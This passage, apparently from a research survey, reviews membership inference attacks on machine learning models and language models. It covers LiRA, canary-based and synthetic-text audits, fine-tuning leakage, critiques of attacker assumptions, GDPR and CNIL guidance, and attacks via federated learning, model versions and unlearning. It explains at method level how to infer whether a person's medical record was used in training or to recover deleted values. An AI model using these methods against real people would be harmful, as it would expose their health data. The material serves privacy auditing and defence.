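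In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model trained on about 51 million texts, or 20 billion tokens.

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

So the earlier attacks were too weak, but the leak was also small. LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC didn't rise or fall steadily with size, and the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the table is a poor guide to how much a leading commercial model would leak. When Hayes and colleagues held the training set at 8.3 million texts instead of scaling it up with the model, bigger models leaked steadily more.

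Repeating the training data made a much bigger difference. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full training set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which amounts to the same number of tokens. Against a model with 140 million parameters trained on only about 500,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. After 13 passes the attack was almost perfect.

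Longer texts and texts with rare words were easier to detect, and an attacker can check for both traits in advance. Texts that the model processed late in training were also easier to detect, because fewer updates followed that could overwrite them, but only the developer knows the training order.

Particular sources can also leak more than the average web page. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, from the browser company Brave, describes CAMIA, an attack that needs no reference models. On scientific papers, against a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, CAMIA raised the TPR at a 1% FPR from 20% to 32%. Brave chose to highlight this example. Running a blind classifier on the same papers would help to show how much of the attack's success comes from the model.

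### One text, 127 training runs

Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the attack would classify a text the same way if the model were retrained. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the texts. This is the game with a fixed record and a fixed dataset. The pooled AUC varied little across the runs, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

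The answers about individual texts varied widely between runs. Hayes and colleagues measure this with the flip rate, the probability that two of the runs disagree about a text. If a share $p$ of the runs call it a member, the flip rate is about $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. They call a text a coin flip if its flip rate is at least 0.487, which means that between 52 and 75 of the 127 runs called it a member. At a 2% FPR, 18% of members were coin flips. About 40% of members had a flip rate of at least 0.4, which means that between 28% and 72% of runs called them members.

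They conclude that for such texts the attack gives no reliable knowledge about membership, which seems too strong. If the attack calls Vera's letter a member in half of the models that trained on it and in 2% of those that didn't, a "member" answer multiplies the odds of membership by 25. An insurer who thought membership 50% likely would then think it 96% likely. The attack would miss half of the models that trained on the letter, but its positive answers would be good evidence.

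That calculation is weak because its 2% false-positive rate is an average over all non-members. For the example text that Hayes and colleagues plot, the "in" and "out" curves overlap heavily, so its own false-positive rate may be well above 2%. The flip rate measures how stable the answers are, not how often they are wrong, so the insurer still needs the text's own true-positive and false-positive rates.

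These models were also trained on about a thirtieth of the text that the usual rule recommends for their size, which is why the attack did better than in the table.

### Texts written to be detected

Developers of large models have long planted canaries made of random tokens, found that the model hardly remembered them, and concluded that it memorises little. Panda and colleagues think that these developers planted the wrong canaries. In their version, a canary is an ordinary text from the test set (the prefix) followed by one surprising token (the secret). They compare several ways of choosing the secret:

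- a random token, as before;
- the rarest tokens in the training data;
- pairs of tokens that are unlikely to follow each other;
- the token that a model considers least likely after that prefix;
- a new token that the developer adds to the vocabulary and uses nowhere else.

They fine-tuned ten models on a collection of conversations called PersonaChat and planted the canaries so that each model saw each one about once. The attack looked only at the loss, with no reference models. These are TPRs at a 1% FPR for four of the models:

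| Model | Random token | Rare token | Unlikely pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

The paper's main comparison, 4.2% against 49.6%, comes from a model on which random tokens did badly. On Llama, the new token did worse than a random one, but unlikely pairs did better than random tokens on all ten models.

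The training objective mattered more than the choice of secret. The figures above come from a common form of fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict only the answer, which here is the secret. When Panda and colleagues had the models learn every token, as in pretraining, the TPR for unlikely pairs fell from 52.4% to 8.4% on Llama and from 59.0% to 7.8% on GPT-2 XL.

They also audited fine-tuning with DP-SGD at a claimed ε of 4, planting 500 of 1,000 canaries in a single run. Averaged over four set-ups with the smallest GPT-2, the measured ε was 0.97 with new tokens, 0.54 with unlikely pairs and 0.09 with random tokens. To get these results, they had to replace the natural prefixes with random ones and show the model each canary about 100 times. The measured ε was 0 when the model was expected to see each canary only once, and also when it was trained to predict every token. The audit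 doesn't show that one ordinary text leaks this much under DP-SGD.

An outsider can choose rare tokens by studying similar public text, but only a developer can add a token to the vocabulary. Vera's letter will never contain a token that appears nowhere else in the data, although an unusual surname next to the name of a rare drug may come close to an unlikely pair of tokens.

### Auditing the text a model writes

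If the hospital keeps its model private and publishes only artificial letters that the model has written, the insurer can't query the model. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who see only such text can still infer membership significantly better than by guessing.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) built a much stronger version of this attack. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

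The canaries came from prompting the original model to write plausible Enron emails at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The emails read normally at a temperature of 0.8, but at 2 they become incoherent after a few sensible lines. These canaries use no private data, so an auditor can read them and insert extra copies freely.

The audit of the released text goes as follows:

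1. Generate 6,000 canaries and insert a random 3,000 of them into the training emails, ten copies each.
2. Fine-tune the model and have it write 100,000 artificial emails.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those 100,000 emails.
4. Score each canary by how much more likely it is under this second model than under the original one.

The idea is that a canary may never appear in the artificial emails but may still shift their wording slightly, and training on all of them adds the small shifts up. The earlier attack from *The Canary's Echo*, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, is the baseline here. Both columns give the TPR at a 1% FPR:

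| Canaries | Copies of each | Counting pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Written at temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

When the training data contains ten copies of each target text, an attacker without access to the private model identifies a third of the canaries and an eighth of the real emails. With three copies, the attacker identifies almost none. Ten copies are realistic for an email that people keep quoting in replies, but not for most patients' letters. The canaries also made up 6.4% of the training data, far more than a developer would normally want in a model for release.

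Mitchell and colleagues summarise leakage with $\mu$. This is the distance, in standard deviations, between two normal curves of equal width that are as easy to tell apart as the scores of inserted and held-out canaries. For the canaries in the first row, $\mu$ is 2.5, which would give a TPR of 57% at a 1% FPR, but the measured TPR is 33%. The two differ because Mitchell and colleagues calculate $\mu$ at many thresholds and report the largest value, so the TPRs are the safer figures.

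The best canary also depends on how much the fine-tuning can memorise. When LoRA trained only a very small add-on to a smaller Gemma model, the model memorised normal-looking canaries best and little of the strange ones. With a larger add-on, the best temperature rose to 2, and with full fine-tuning the model memorised even random tokens. An auditor who tests a lightly fine-tuned model with gibberish may therefore miss its memorisation of ordinary letters.

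### One deployed model and no others

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, consider an attacker who faces a single deployed model and can't train any others. Instead of asking many models about one record, this attacker asks the one model about many similar records, or neighbours. If $s(x)$ is the model's logit for record $x$, and $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$ are its neighbours, the attacker estimates

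$$\hat{\mu}_{out} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(\tilde{x}_j)$$

and the standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_{out}$ in the same way, then uses them in offline LiRA. In the earlier example with blood tests, Vera's logit was 0.90. If patients like her, none of them in the training data, have logits averaging 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.4, she scores 0.96, just as she did with reference models.

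Neighbours that are too far from Vera's record provide little information about Vera, but if they are too close, a model that memorised her record will be unusually confident about them too. Rita and colleagues found no reliable way to determine the right distance in advance. They take neighbours from the test set or use an image generator to produce variations of the target picture.

They tested the method only on image classifiers, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models per setting. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the TPR at a 0.1% FPR was 23% with a plain loss threshold, 85% with the best version of their attack and 97% with offline LiRA. However, their best version scores the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, which an outsider doesn't have.

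The versions that need only the deployed model are less consistent. On CIFAR-100, the attack scored 75% with neighbours from the test set and nearly 96% with generated ones, while the plain loss threshold scored 99%. For the generated neighbours, Rita and colleagues tried many generator settings and report the highest score, but an attacker who can't check their guesses couldn't tell which setting was best.

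They leave language models to future work, but Mattern and co-authors had already compared the loss on a text with the loss on slightly altered versions of it. Duan and colleagues found this attack, among others, largely ineffective on pretrained models. Rewording a letter can raise its loss just because the new wording is clumsier, so suitable variants may be harder to make for text than for pictures. The method might still work on a fine-tuned model that retains a stronger trace of the text.

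### Is fine-tuning riskier than pretraining?

Fine-tuning should leak more than pretraining, because the private set is small and the developer may train on it several times. The most direct support comes from Hayes and colleagues, who used the same attack on the same kind of text and found that the AUC rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1 as the model trained repeatedly on a small set. A small set isn't enough by itself, since the model trained for one pass on 500,000 texts had an AUC of only 0.604.

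The canary results are weaker evidence because they come from texts designed to be memorable. Panda et al. and Mitchell et al. found high TPRs on such texts after fine-tuning, whereas Hayes et al. tested random web pages.

Results on ordinary clinical text were much less alarming. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a public model fine-tuned to answer questions about hospital records. They scored 10,000 question–answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data by the loss on the answer. The AUC was 0.539, and the TPR at a 1% FPR was 1.5%. The AUC was almost the same (0.540) when they reworded the pairs with ChatGPT to imitate an attacker who doesn't have the exact text.

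This is a pooled result from a simple attack without reference models, so some patients may be far more exposed. It also treats each pair as a separate record, while the insurer wants to learn about a patient. Panda and colleagues cite work by Kandpal and co-authors in which attackers tested a person's texts together and succeeded more often. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.539 puts their means 0.14 standard deviations apart. Testing pairs together helps because adding up the scores of $k$ independent pairs multiplies that distance by $\sqrt{k}$. With 200 independent pairs about Vera, the distance would be about 2 and the AUC would be 0.92. Pairs about the same patient aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a result near 0.5 for single texts doesn't show that a patient with a long record is safe.

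### Who chose the text, and what the attacker saw

"Targeted" and "black-box" cover very different arrangements in these audits:

| Audit | Who chose the texts | What the attacker sees | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Nobody, a random draw | The loss | 128 similar models, half of them trained on the text |
| Panda and colleagues | The developer, who writes the canaries | Token probabilities | Token frequencies in similar text, or control of the vocabulary |
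| Mitchell and colleagues, fine-tuned model | The auditor, who generates the canaries | Probabilities of whole texts | The original model |
| Mitchell and colleagues, released emails | The auditor, who generates the canaries | 100,000 artificial emails | The original model and the means to fine-tune it |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Nobody, a random draw | Token probabilities | The question and answer, exact or reworded |

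Of the five audits, only the one of the released emails could run on text alone, and it used 100,000 emails. The others need probabilities or the loss, which a chat window doesn't show. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes another audit that uses only the text the model writes, but it covers private examples that a company places in the prompt rather than in the training set. The auditor adds a canary to those examples and asks the model to give one answer if the canary is there and another if it isn't. When the company's defence combines several answers and adds noise, the auditor reads the result directly after that step, which an ordinary user can't do.

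No outside party in these audits named one real person's text beforehand, as the insurer does with Vera's letter. The hospital could run that test for its own fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma once in four hours on 32 chips, and the one-billion-parameter version in an hour on 16. An audit with 200 models, like that of Knolle and colleagues, would take about 3,200 chip-hours with the smaller Gemma, roughly a sixth of what Mitchell and colleagues used for their whole study. It would take 25,600 chip-hours with the larger one, about a third more than the whole study.

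## Whether a real attacker has these powers

When the hospital audits its own model by acting as the insurer, it has advantages that no insurer has. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, who object to membership inference as a privacy metric, argue that most published attacks have had similar advantages. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, including Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, ran a new test of LiRA, the attack that compares a model's confidence with that of reference models trained with and without the record. They gave the attacker 256 reference models but removed other advantages. Because the two papers share authors, they aren't independent support for each other.

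Their case is that evaluations usually give the attacker:

- the complete target record and its correct label;
- data like the training data, and the training recipe;
- a model that is far more confident about its training records than about new ones;
- a score threshold that produces exactly the intended false-positive rate;
- even odds that the target is a member.

The data and the recipe matter more for some targets than for others. Small errors in the recipe weaken the attack only a little, but having no data from the target's class is a serious handicap. An insurer has plenty of blood tests, but probably few from patients about to receive immunotherapy.

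### The record and its label

The label in the hospital's data is whether Vera's cancer responded to treatment. An insurer who knows this label already knows that she had cancer, so it has no reason to attack. An attacker without the label can test both possible labels and answer "member" if either looks suspicious, which at most doubles the false-positive rate.

The blood values are a bigger obstacle. A test from the insurer's own medical examination, taken on another day, isn't the record the hospital used. Anyone with the hospital's own printout probably knows that Vera was a patient there. The assumption is more plausible for a thief who steals files from a laboratory that serves many hospitals, and who would then have thousands of exact blood tests with names but no diagnoses. An attacker may also not need the full record. In the medical audit by Knolle and colleagues, some patients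 remained exposed when the attacker had only 20 of 64 features.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer also make an argument, the membership paradox, that doesn't depend on the attack. If the training data cover only part of a population, somebody else may match everything the attacker knows about Vera, so she can plausibly deny that the record is hers. If the data cover the whole population, everybody is a member, so there is no membership to infer. In that case, the attacker can learn a secret attribute only if all the matching records have the same value for it.

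This argument is strong if the attacker knows only Vera's age, sex and postcode. It is weak for the laboratory thief, because hardly anyone else will share a long list of exact blood values. The attacker also doesn't need to work out a secret attribute if every patient in the data has cancer. The paper acknowledges that membership can be sensitive by itself in such a context, and this context applies to SCORPIO.

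### Models trained to generalise

In *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) surveyed earlier attacks and found that most had reported high success only on overfitted models. LiRA did well on more accurate models, but Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues point out that these were still overconfident. They reproduced the original CIFAR-10 training and got 99.9% accuracy on training pictures and 93.6% on new ones, but the average loss was 71 times as high on the new pictures.

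They then trained models with standard measures against overfitting, such as altering the pictures more heavily and randomly switching off parts of the network. In a third version, they also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public picture collection. For each version, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and attacked each model in turn, using the other 255 as reference models.

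| Data and training | Accuracy on new pictures | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and pretrained | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, original training | 69.3% | 15.8% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.2% | 3.1% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting and pretrained | 83.6% | 2.4% | 0.68 |

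Ordinary training produced a model that classified German traffic signs with 98.7% accuracy, and the attack's true positive rate was 0.27% even without extra measures. Across 41 configurations, the attack's success rose with the ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack.

These results are good news for most people in a training set. They also give developers a reason to reduce overfitting before they consider adding noise, since the pretrained models were more accurate and leaked less. However, pretraining protects only the records used for fine-tuning, not those in the pretraining data.

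All the figures in the table are pooled, so they can't show whether the most exposed pictures became safe. Other counts in the same paper suggest that some did not. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the measures against overfitting but no pretraining. Their counts imply that, in an average repeat, LiRA recognised about 120 of the 50,000 pictures in at least half of the 128 models that had trained on them and wrongly flagged them in none of the 128 that hadn't. A record like this is still dangerously exposed, even though no false alarms in 128 models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.3%.

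Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues find it paradoxical that sensitive fields such as medicine demand accurate, well-regularised models, which LiRA attacks least successfully. They also list conditions under which the measures used to build such models may fail, including scarce data and rare classes, and medicine often has both. The medical models of Knolle and colleagues came close to published diagnostic performance, yet a small group of patients remained highly vulnerable.

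### What a "member" verdict is worth

An attack with a TPR of 37% and an FPR of 1% is reliable in the standard test, where half the candidates are members. Of every 1,000 candidates, it correctly flags 185 members and wrongly flags 5 non-members. If only 10 of the 1,000 are members, it flags about 4 of them and about 10 of the 990 non-members, so most of the candidates it flags are not members.

In general, if a share $p$ of the candidates are members, the share of "member" verdicts that are right is

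$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot TPR}{p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR}.$$

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer take this formula from Jayaraman and co-authors (2021), who argued for testing attacks with realistic shares of members. The middle column below applies the formula to the attack above. In the last column, the attacker must choose a threshold strict enough for 95% of the verdicts to be right. The target in that column is record A from the earlier example, whose score rises by two standard deviations when a model trains on it.

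| Share of candidates who are members | Precision at 37% TPR and 1% FPR | TPR against record A if 95% of verdicts must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 54% |
| 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.6% |

With 1% members, the attacker in the last column needs an FPR of about 0.0003%. That is far too low to measure on one record, so the attacker has to trust the fitted curve.

Some attacks remain precise when few of the candidates are members. Jayaraman and co-authors' attack on a model trained on shopping records had a precision of 98% when half the candidates were members and 97.5% when about 9% were. The model was badly overfitted, though, with 100% accuracy on its training records and 71% on new ones.

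The attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing who the members are. Evaluators have often set it using the target model's scores for known members and non-members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues show the effect at an intended FPR of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allows only 0.25 false positives. The threshold therefore ends up above every non-member's score, and the precision is 100% by construction.

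A real attacker can only carry over a threshold from the reference models. For each target model, the researchers used the median threshold of the other 255, and the precision fell:

| CIFAR-10 training | 50% members | 10% members | 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting and pretrained | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

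On the models with less overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. It varied enormously between models, so a few with very high rates must account for much of the average. An attacker can't tell whether the model they are attacking is one of those.

For a targeted attack, $p$ is the probability that Vera is a member, given everything the attacker knew beforehand. It needn't equal the share of members in the population. An insurer who picks names from the telephone directory starts with $p$ far below 1%, while one who knows that Vera lives near the hospital and stopped work for six months might start at 30%. A positive verdict multiplies the odds of membership by 37 in both cases, which would raise the second insurer's probability to 94%.

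Some harms don't require 95% certainty. An insurer whose confidence that Vera is a member rises from 1% to 27% may quietly raise her premium without having to prove anything. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer require at least 95% precision because people can deny their membership if the verdict is weaker. That standard is right for a public accusation but too strict for a private decision. They accept that weaker verdicts can give an attacker leads to follow up.

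### Thirteen attacks against a checklist

The critical review turns these objections into conditions that an attack must meet to be a real threat. Besides data that allow a sensitive disclosure, it requires:

1. a model whose accuracy on training records is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new ones;
2. a model whose accuracy is within 5% of the best known for the task;
3. some members identified with an FPR near zero, and a precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members;
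4. a reasonable cost, which the authors rate as high if the attack needs two or more extra models.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer applied this list to 13 well-known black-box attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information met the overfitting condition. The model's accuracy was competitive in 12 of the 50 combinations where it was known. The verdicts were reliable in 16 of the 61, and 8 of the 13 attacks required too much computation. No attack met all four conditions. The attack by Long and colleagues on handwritten digits came close, failing only because it needed 50 extra models.

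The counts show how rarely researchers have tested attacks on models that a company would deploy. They are weaker evidence that such attacks would fail, because an untested attack might still succeed. Counting only experiments that meet every condition also leaves out some that came close. For example, LiRA's CIFAR-10 test narrowly met the overfitting condition and met the reliability condition, but the target model was 90% accurate when the best known model was 99.5% accurate.

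The cost condition is the least convincing. Under it, an attack is disproportionate if it costs more than training the target model. That rules out most attacks on large language models, but small models are cheap to train. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained 256 CIFAR-10 models in about 29 hours, at seven minutes each. An insurer who wanted to attack a hospital's small model could easily afford this, and would weigh the cost against the value of the information, not against what the hospital paid for training.

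### Why an auditor might still assume the worst

A hospital doesn't know who will attack its model, or what they will have stolen or bought. An audit that assumes a well-informed attacker therefore also covers many weaker ones. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept this use and call LiRA useful for an upper bound on leakage, although a better attack may find more leakage.

Knolle and colleagues attacked public chest X-ray models using only one public reference model, which is evidence that attackers may not need many resources. Their result does not answer the objection that such attacks are unreliable, because the AUCs were low and the attack may partly have recognised the hospital instead of the patient.

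A strong audit can still mislead a developer who uses it to list the people who need protection. For each of the 12 repeats of the CIFAR-10 experiment, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues listed the pictures that LiRA flagged in at least one model at an intended FPR of 0.001%. The 12 lists together contained 4,833 pictures, but only 367 were on all of them. Ranking the pictures by the gap between their "in" and "out" scores gave more consistent results. Two repeats shared on average 330 of their 500 highest-ranked pictures, and most of the pictures that dropped out were still near the top. A hospital that wants to protect its most exposed patients should therefore include a generous share from the top of the ranking, not only those above a strict threshold.

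### Membership as evidence in a dispute

Vera could also run the attack herself, to show that the hospital trained on her record without permission. She would have to convince a court, so a false accusation would matter much more to her than to an insurer.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how the accused could respond:

1. An investigator attacks the model and gives the judge a list of likely members, with evidence that the attack's overall FPR is low.
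2. The judge passes the list to the accused.
3. The accused produces records that resemble those on the list but can't have been in the training data, for example because they date from after training.
4. The judge has the attack tested on these records. If it calls many of them members, the judge dismisses the case.

Rezaei and Liu obtained non-members that resemble members by searching other public datasets, generating new records, and altering existing non-members until the network represented them like members. The false positive rate on these look-alikes was up to several thousand times as high as on the whole dataset. They compare this with forensic science, where experts calculate the chance of a random DNA match within the relevant ethnic group. In firearm tests, the rate of false matches rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when researchers stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the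 candidates.

The altered records are the weakest part of the defence, because they mainly show that somebody with the model's parameters can fool the test. The natural look-alikes are a serious problem for Vera, because if the hospital trained on three patients with similar blood values, the model may be confident about her as a result. The objection matters less when the look-alikes are records of the same person. If a face recognition model can't distinguish two photographs of Vera, a positive verdict is still evidence that its developers used pictures of her.

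Zhang and co-authors (2024) object that the claimant usually can't know the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test would return "member" if the company had trained in the same way without the disputed record. Only the company could run that experiment. The claimant can train reference models, but has to guess the company's data and training recipe. Nor can the claimant use records from after the training date instead, as the flawed benchmarks for language models showed.

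The exception is a record whose inclusion depended on chance. Suppose an author writes 1,000 versions of a sentence, each with a different random number, and publishes one chosen at random. As with the cryptographic keys that Rossi and colleagues tested, a model that had never seen the published version would have its lowest loss on that version only once in 1,000 times, however the company trained it. The author has to do this before training, so the method can't help with old blood values.

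Even if the false-positive rate is trustworthy, the probability that the company is innocent also depends on how strong the suspicion was before the test. If this test detects half of the models that trained on the sentence, a positive result multiplies the odds that the company trained on it by 500. That raises a prior probability of 10% to 98%, but a prior of 1% to only 83%. The claimant still needs other evidence, such as signs that the company copied the website. A court that can order the company to disclose its training data may not need the inference.

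### What official bodies ask for

European data protection law raises a question much like the critics'. Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that an assessment of whether data are anonymous must consider the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify somebody, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer cite the recital to support their cost condition.

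The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this question for AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. According to the French regulator's summary of the opinion, CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the GDPR applies to many models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. A developer who wants a model to fall outside the law will very often have to show that it resists privacy attacks.

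A hospital that calls its model anonymous has to say which attackers it considered. In a public consultation, CNIL (2025) asked contributors to describe possible attackers, including their motives, money, technical resources and access to the model. Nobody with a technical role directly linked to information security answered, which suggests that such descriptions may rest on little practical knowledge.

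CNIL's page also announced PANAME, a project to build a software library for privacy audits with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise unit PEReN and a research programme led by the computer science institute Inria. CNIL said that research on attacks was scattered, that its code was often unsuited to industry, and that there was no common standard. In spring 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to test the library. It asked whether they could provide the model's loss, raw scores or gradients, as well as shadow models. A developer may have all of these, but an outsider who can only use the model through a web form has none of them. CNIL also told participants not to base decisions about individuals on the results.

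The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). The news digest Data Governance Signal reports that about thirty volunteer companies had tried the tool, that it supports black-box and white-box attacks, and that its makers warn a clean result can't rule out leakage.

Testing with a developer's powers is compatible with a law about reasonably likely means if the auditor runs the attacks in the right order. The hospital can first attack its model with full records and many reference models. If that finds nothing, a less informed insurer is unlikely to do better with the same kind of attack. If it shows that Vera is exposed, the hospital can repeat the attack without her label, with only part of her record, or with a single public reference model. If she is still exposed, the hospital will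 struggle to justify calling the model anonymous. If she isn't, the hospital has evidence for that claim. However, an attack that is too expensive today may be affordable in five years, when copies of the model may still be in use.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer think regulators should consider relaxing their requirements. They advise developers to check first whether the data would allow an unequivocal disclosure. If it would not, they advise against protections that reduce accuracy. If it would, they recommend preventing overfitting and treating the problematic records, for example by replacing unusual values with artificial ones. This would avoid the loss of accuracy from differential privacy, but the developer would have to identify every exposed patient. The experiments on the onion effect suggest that treating the most unusual records may expose others.

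NIST Special Publication 800-226, by Near and colleagues, gives guidelines on differential privacy, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. A hospital with a strong guarantee therefore doesn't have to argue about which attackers are realistic. But at ε = 8 the guarantee hardly limits an attacker, so a hospital that accepts such a value to keep its model accurate still has to make that argument.

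## Attackers and harms outside the threat model

In the targeted black-box game, the adversary has one complete record, can query one trained model, had no influence on its training, and wants to learn only whether the record was in the training data. A hospital's model can pass an audit under these assumptions and still be vulnerable to an attacker with different knowledge, access, or goals.

### Seeing more than the finished model's answers

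If the hospital publishes its model's parameters, an attacker can use a white-box attack. The one by Suri and colleagues, which relies on knowing all the other training records, found 7.5% of members in the shopping data at an FPR of 0.1%, against 1.0% for LiRA. Its lead was larger than at an FPR of 1%. Nearly all the gain came from combining the two terms that require the parameters. On a smaller version of the dataset, using the size of the target record's push on the parameters alone found 0.1% of members. Using only the alignment of that push with the push from the other records found 0.7%, and using both found 16.7%.

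Jebreel and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their review, arguing that outsiders rarely have a model's parameters and would gain little from them. But outsiders do have the parameters whenever a company publishes them. The claim that outsiders would gain little relies on a theorem by Sablayrolles and colleagues, and Suri and colleagues reject the theorem's assumption about training.

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. In each round, every hospital trains the current model on its own patients and sends the changed parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result. The server therefore sees many intermediate models. *United We Defend* (2026) describes FedMIA, an attack that uses the other hospitals' models as reference models, so the attacker gets a new set every round without training any. In each round, the attack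 measures the target record's loss under every hospital's model, estimates the "out" curve from the hospitals it isn't targeting, and checks whether the targeted hospital's loss is unusually low. It then combines the evidence from all the rounds.

A participant can also interfere with training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists an active attack in which a participant raises the shared model's loss on chosen records and measures how far it falls again. A steep fall suggests that another participant is training on the record. The survey also lists source inference, which identifies the participant that supplied a record. If one participant is a cancer centre, learning that it supplied Vera's record could reveal more about her than her membership does. Salem and colleagues note that privacy games don't fit federated learning well, because a game is a sequence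 of steps and federated training has many parties acting at once.

### Comparing several versions

Models and statistics also change over time. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, study an attacker who sees every version. Suppose 100 new patients join the hospital's data each month, and the hospital publishes the average levels of 1,000 blood proteins over all patients so far. If $\hat\mu_t$ is the published average after month $t$, the attacker can calculate the average over that month's new patients alone:

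$$\bar{X}_t = t\,\hat\mu_t - (t-1)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}.$$

Vera joined in the tenth month and is a typical patient. In the average over all 1,000 patients, her leakage score $m$ is 1, and the best attack detects her 9.2% of the time at a 1% FPR, as in the earlier table. In the recovered average over 100 patients, $m$ is 10, and the attack detects her 80% of the time. Five years after the hospital started, the latest average covers 6,000 patients, and an attack on it alone would detect her only 2.8% of the time, but an attacker who has the releases from months nine and ten can still detect her 80% of the time.

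The attacker has to know when the target's record would have entered the data, which an insurer may be able to work out from the date of her treatment. An attacker who doesn't know can test every month and take the strongest result. In the simulations of Michel and colleagues, this was weaker than attacking with the date known but stronger than attacking the final average.

With query access to a trained model, the attacker can compare the loss on Vera's record just before and after the update that may have included it. Michel and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier for pictures of clothes, trained using DP-SGD with a claimed ε of 8. A white-box version gave a higher measured ε and was the only attack whose lower bound stayed above zero as the number of releases grew. Each update in these experiments used only new data. If the hospital retrains on all its data every time, Vera's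 record also affects every later version, so the analysis doesn't directly apply.

Deleting a record makes the comparison even easier. Suppose Vera withdraws her consent, and the hospital recalculates its averages without her. If mean haemoglobin was 13.9000 over 1,000 patients and is 13.8969 over the remaining 999, anyone with both averages can calculate that hers was $1{,}000 \times 13.9000 - 999 \times 13.8969 \approx 17.0$, which neither average reveals alone.

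Trained models can leak in a similar way. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared a model's answers before and after a deletion. In several cases this attack worked better than ordinary membership inference, especially on models that generalise well, where ordinary attacks tend to struggle. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that deleted records can be recovered almost perfectly from linear regression models. In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) attacked several kinds of model after deletions and proved that a formal requirement called deletion compliance would prevent such attacks.

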